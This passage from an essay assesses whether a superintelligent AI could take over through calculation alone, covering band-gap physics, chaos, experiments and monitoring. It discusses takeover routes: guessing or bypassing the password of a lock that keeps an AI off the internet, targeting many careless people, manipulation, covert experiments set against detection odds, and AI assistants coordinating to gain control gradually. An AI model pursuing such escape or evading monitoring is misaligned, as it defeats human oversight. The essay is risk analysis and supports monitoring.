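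Better hardware explains only a small part of that difference. An older version of the program, which ran on ordinary processors, handled 10,976 electrons in under 2,000 core-hours. On titotal's computer that would be about

2,000 / 128 ≈ 16 hours,

not counting a preliminary DFT calculation. The older result dates from 2020 at the latest, so the example of 19 millennia was out of date when titotal gave it.

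A faster GW calculation is no more accurate, though. Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, tested the most advanced practical version on about 100 materials. Its band gaps were off by about 0.3 electronvolts (eV) on average, and most useful band gaps are between 1 and 3 eV. It was still accurate enough to expose some doubtful measurements. For barium oxide, one experiment had reported 4.8 eV, but the calculation gave 4.07 eV and two older experiments agreed with it. However, the method gets diamond nearly right only because two errors almost cancel, and an AI could not count on that happening with an unfamiliar material.

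In 2023 titotal was unsure whether machine learning would help. Most machine-learning methods learned from DFT results and so inherited DFT's errors, but titotal allowed that someone might find a better version of the missing term. Microsoft researchers have since done this for molecules. In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network called Skala to supply the term, using about 400,000 energy differences, most of them from calculations that require far more computation than DFT. On a standard set of chemistry tests, Skala's average error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole (a unit of chemical energy), compared with 3.23 for the best N⁴ method in the paper. The computation Skala needs still grows as N³.

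To predict experiments reliably, calculations need errors no larger than about 1 kilocalorie per mole. Skala, which uses machine learning, achieves that on one group of tests, which measure the energy needed to separate fairly simple molecules into atoms. This answers part of titotal's doubt by showing that machine learning can improve accuracy as well as speed. However, these tests did not include band gaps.

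Carvalho, Marif and colleagues (2026), in *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps*, tried machine learning on titotal's problem. They trained a network on materials with measured band gaps to predict the error of a fast DFT calculation. For materials the network had not seen, the correction halved the average error to 0.47 eV. Half of the materials in their data had band gaps below 2.2 eV, and for those, accuracy to within 1% would mean an error of no more than about 0.02 eV. On a separate set of 132 materials, some of which the network had seen, the error was 0.41 eV, compared with 0.28 eV for GW. The corrected DFT calculation took about a thousandth of the computation that GW did.

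An engineer who wants a material for solar cells might look for a band gap between 1.0 and 1.5 eV. The corrected calculations missed 42 of the 73 materials with measured band gaps in that range. A method like this can help laboratories decide what to test first, but it cannot replace them. It also depends on their earlier measurements, and using a larger but less reliable set made its predictions worse.

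### Information that thinking cannot supply

Measured band gaps also vary. Where Carvalho and colleagues found several published values for one material, they typically differed by about 0.1 eV, more than four times titotal's 1% margin. Some of that variation comes from differences between real samples. As titotal points out, even with an exact solution of the Schrödinger equation, no one could calculate the band gap of a particular block of silicon without knowing its temperature, pressure and impurities.

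titotal's other example is a password. An employee of an AI company chats with a new model for a week. The employee has also chosen the password, of at most ten characters, for a lock that keeps the model off the internet. Could the model guess it on the first try from the chat alone? Ten lower-case letters or digits allow

36¹⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵

passwords. The model could do far better than chance, because people choose memorable passwords and the chat would reveal the employee's language and perhaps their age and education. But suppose the model learns that the password is the name of the employee's first cat, which a stranger named 20 years ago. The chat contains almost no information about that stranger's taste in names. The model could try a common cat name, and greater intelligence would barely improve its chances.

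Commenters replied that a clever AI would look for a flaw in the software instead of guessing, and titotal agreed that this would be the smarter approach. An AI might also need only one careless person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 0.1% chance of guessing each of 1,000 people's passwords on the first try. The chance that at least one guess works is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Missing information firmly limits a single guess about a single person, but it matters much less when an AI can choose among many targets.

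### Errors that grow

Even when an AI can measure what it needs to know, the measurement may not be precise enough. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so predictions soon fail however good the computer is. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) gives the example of a ball bouncing between three round discs, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the next.

Suppose the ball is a small distance d off its expected path. It strikes the curved disc at a slightly different place, where the surface has turned by an extra angle of at least d/2 (with d in centimetres and the angle in radians). The bounce doubles that angle, and over the next 5 cm the ball drifts off course by at least

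2 × (d/2) × 5 = 5d.

Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.024 metres

after 12 bounces. That is 2.4 cm, enough for the ball to miss the next disc altogether. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely would make its speed less certain. Better instruments also help very slowly. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and a million times the precision adds only about nine more.

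*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies the same reasoning to the weather and the brain. Detailed weather forecasts more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than historical averages. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can also behave chaotically, and according to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), errors in predicting them typically grow in less than a second. If this chaos affects what people do, an exact simulation of a person would soon diverge from the real person.

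If chaos prevents exact long-term predictions of human behavior, an AI could not plan a takeover that began with one carefully chosen remark and depended on a long chain of such predictions. AI Impacts acknowledges that few people worry about AI for this reason. Precise, long-term control of a person would also be harder, but ordinary manipulation might not be, since con artists deceive people without simulating their neurons. AI Impacts suggests studying the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, which would be a better guide than chaos theory to the limits of persuasion.

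A reply on LessWrong, *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, objects that the argument proves too much, because people also live in a chaotic world and still make plans that work. Sometimes they can remove the chaos, for example by vibrating a double pendulum rapidly so that it stays upright. They can also avoid it. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball and aim it at ramps, away from the discs that make its path unpredictable. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* remarked that control usually looks like this. A player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would only have to predict one bounce ahead.

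### Plans that tolerate error

The limits on calculation, information and prediction count most against a plan that has to work the first time. titotal estimates a more than 99% chance that at least one step of Yudkowsky's scenario is infeasible to calculate. But titotal describes the judgements about individual steps as guesses, and does not conclude that an AI takeover is impossible.

Experiments would improve an AI's chances, but they take time and people might notice them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plan has five steps and that each has a 50% chance of working the first time. Without experiments, the whole plan succeeds with a probability of

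0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

An AI that can repeat the steps that fail would need about ten tries on average to complete all five. If each try has a 10% chance of alerting someone, the chance that ten tries go unnoticed is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

If closer monitoring raised the chance of detection to 20% per try, the chance of ten tries all going undetected would fall to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For this reason, titotal suggests that monitoring for experiments by AI systems could be an important safety measure.

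An AI might also be able to solve a different problem instead of the one that physicists find intractable. Commenters gave the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Calculating those shapes exactly is intractable too, but AlphaFold learned from structures already measured and did far better than earlier methods. titotal replied that success on one problem does not show that another is equally easy, and that AlphaFold's accuracy was more like 90% than 99.9%.

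AlphaFold needed decades of laboratory results, so whether an AI could skip experiments depends partly on how much it could learn from existing results. In a separate discussion of such microscopic machines, one commenter gave 10,000 of the smartest engineers and scientists perhaps a 40% chance of designing working ones if they could think for a billion years, with limited computing power and no useful experiments. Nobody can test that estimate, but it shows that someone can take the difficulties titotal describes seriously without considering them decisive.

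The same commenter thought the question mattered little, because weaker AI systems would make humanity obsolete before one that powerful existed. An AI could also pay or persuade people to do experiments for it, or choose a plan that needs no new science. If companies came to depend on AI assistants as capable as the best human experts, the assistants could gradually take control with existing technology by coordinating with one another. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly argued that an AI asked for advice could produce plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

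titotal complains that "it would think of something else" can answer an objection to any plan, however absurd. This is a fair demand for evidence from anyone who is confident of a sudden takeover. It has less force against the gradual route, which does not depend on an unknown invention.

### How much experiments would slow AI down

Success at theory does not remove the need for experiments. AI can already do difficult theoretical work, and *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tests how well AI agents solve theoretical physics problems on their own. But a researcher developing a new material often has to find out by experiment what is in the sample before there is a well-defined problem to solve.

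Cheaper theory could also leave scientists with more ideas than they can test. A simple calculation shows how strongly experiments could then hold progress back. Suppose a project spends 60% of its time on thinking and calculation and 40% on experiments. If AI makes the thinking 1,000 times as fast and leaves the experiments unchanged, the project speeds up by a factor of only

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/1,000) ≈ 2.5.

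But a better theorist also needs fewer experiments. If an AI needed only one in five of them, experiments would take 8% of the project's original time, and the project would run about 12 times as fast. An AI could therefore greatly speed up technology even if it couldn't skip experiments altogether.

The size of the effect depends on the technology. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), many people have studied how capable AI might become, but hardly anyone has estimated how hard particular technologies would be to develop with its help. Epoch AI proposes that researchers choose a technology, specify what the AI can do, and estimate how long development would take.

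Calculations of this kind have sometimes succeeded, and theory can be decades ahead of building and testing. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid fuels could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples from the successes and that the failures might look much worse.

Physical work may therefore be the slower half of technological change, but some of it could still be fast. Epoch AI knows of only one public analysis of the type it wants, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. That estimate assumes the robots already exist, and it concerns making more of a known design, whereas Yudkowsky's scenario requires an AI to invent machines that nobody has built.
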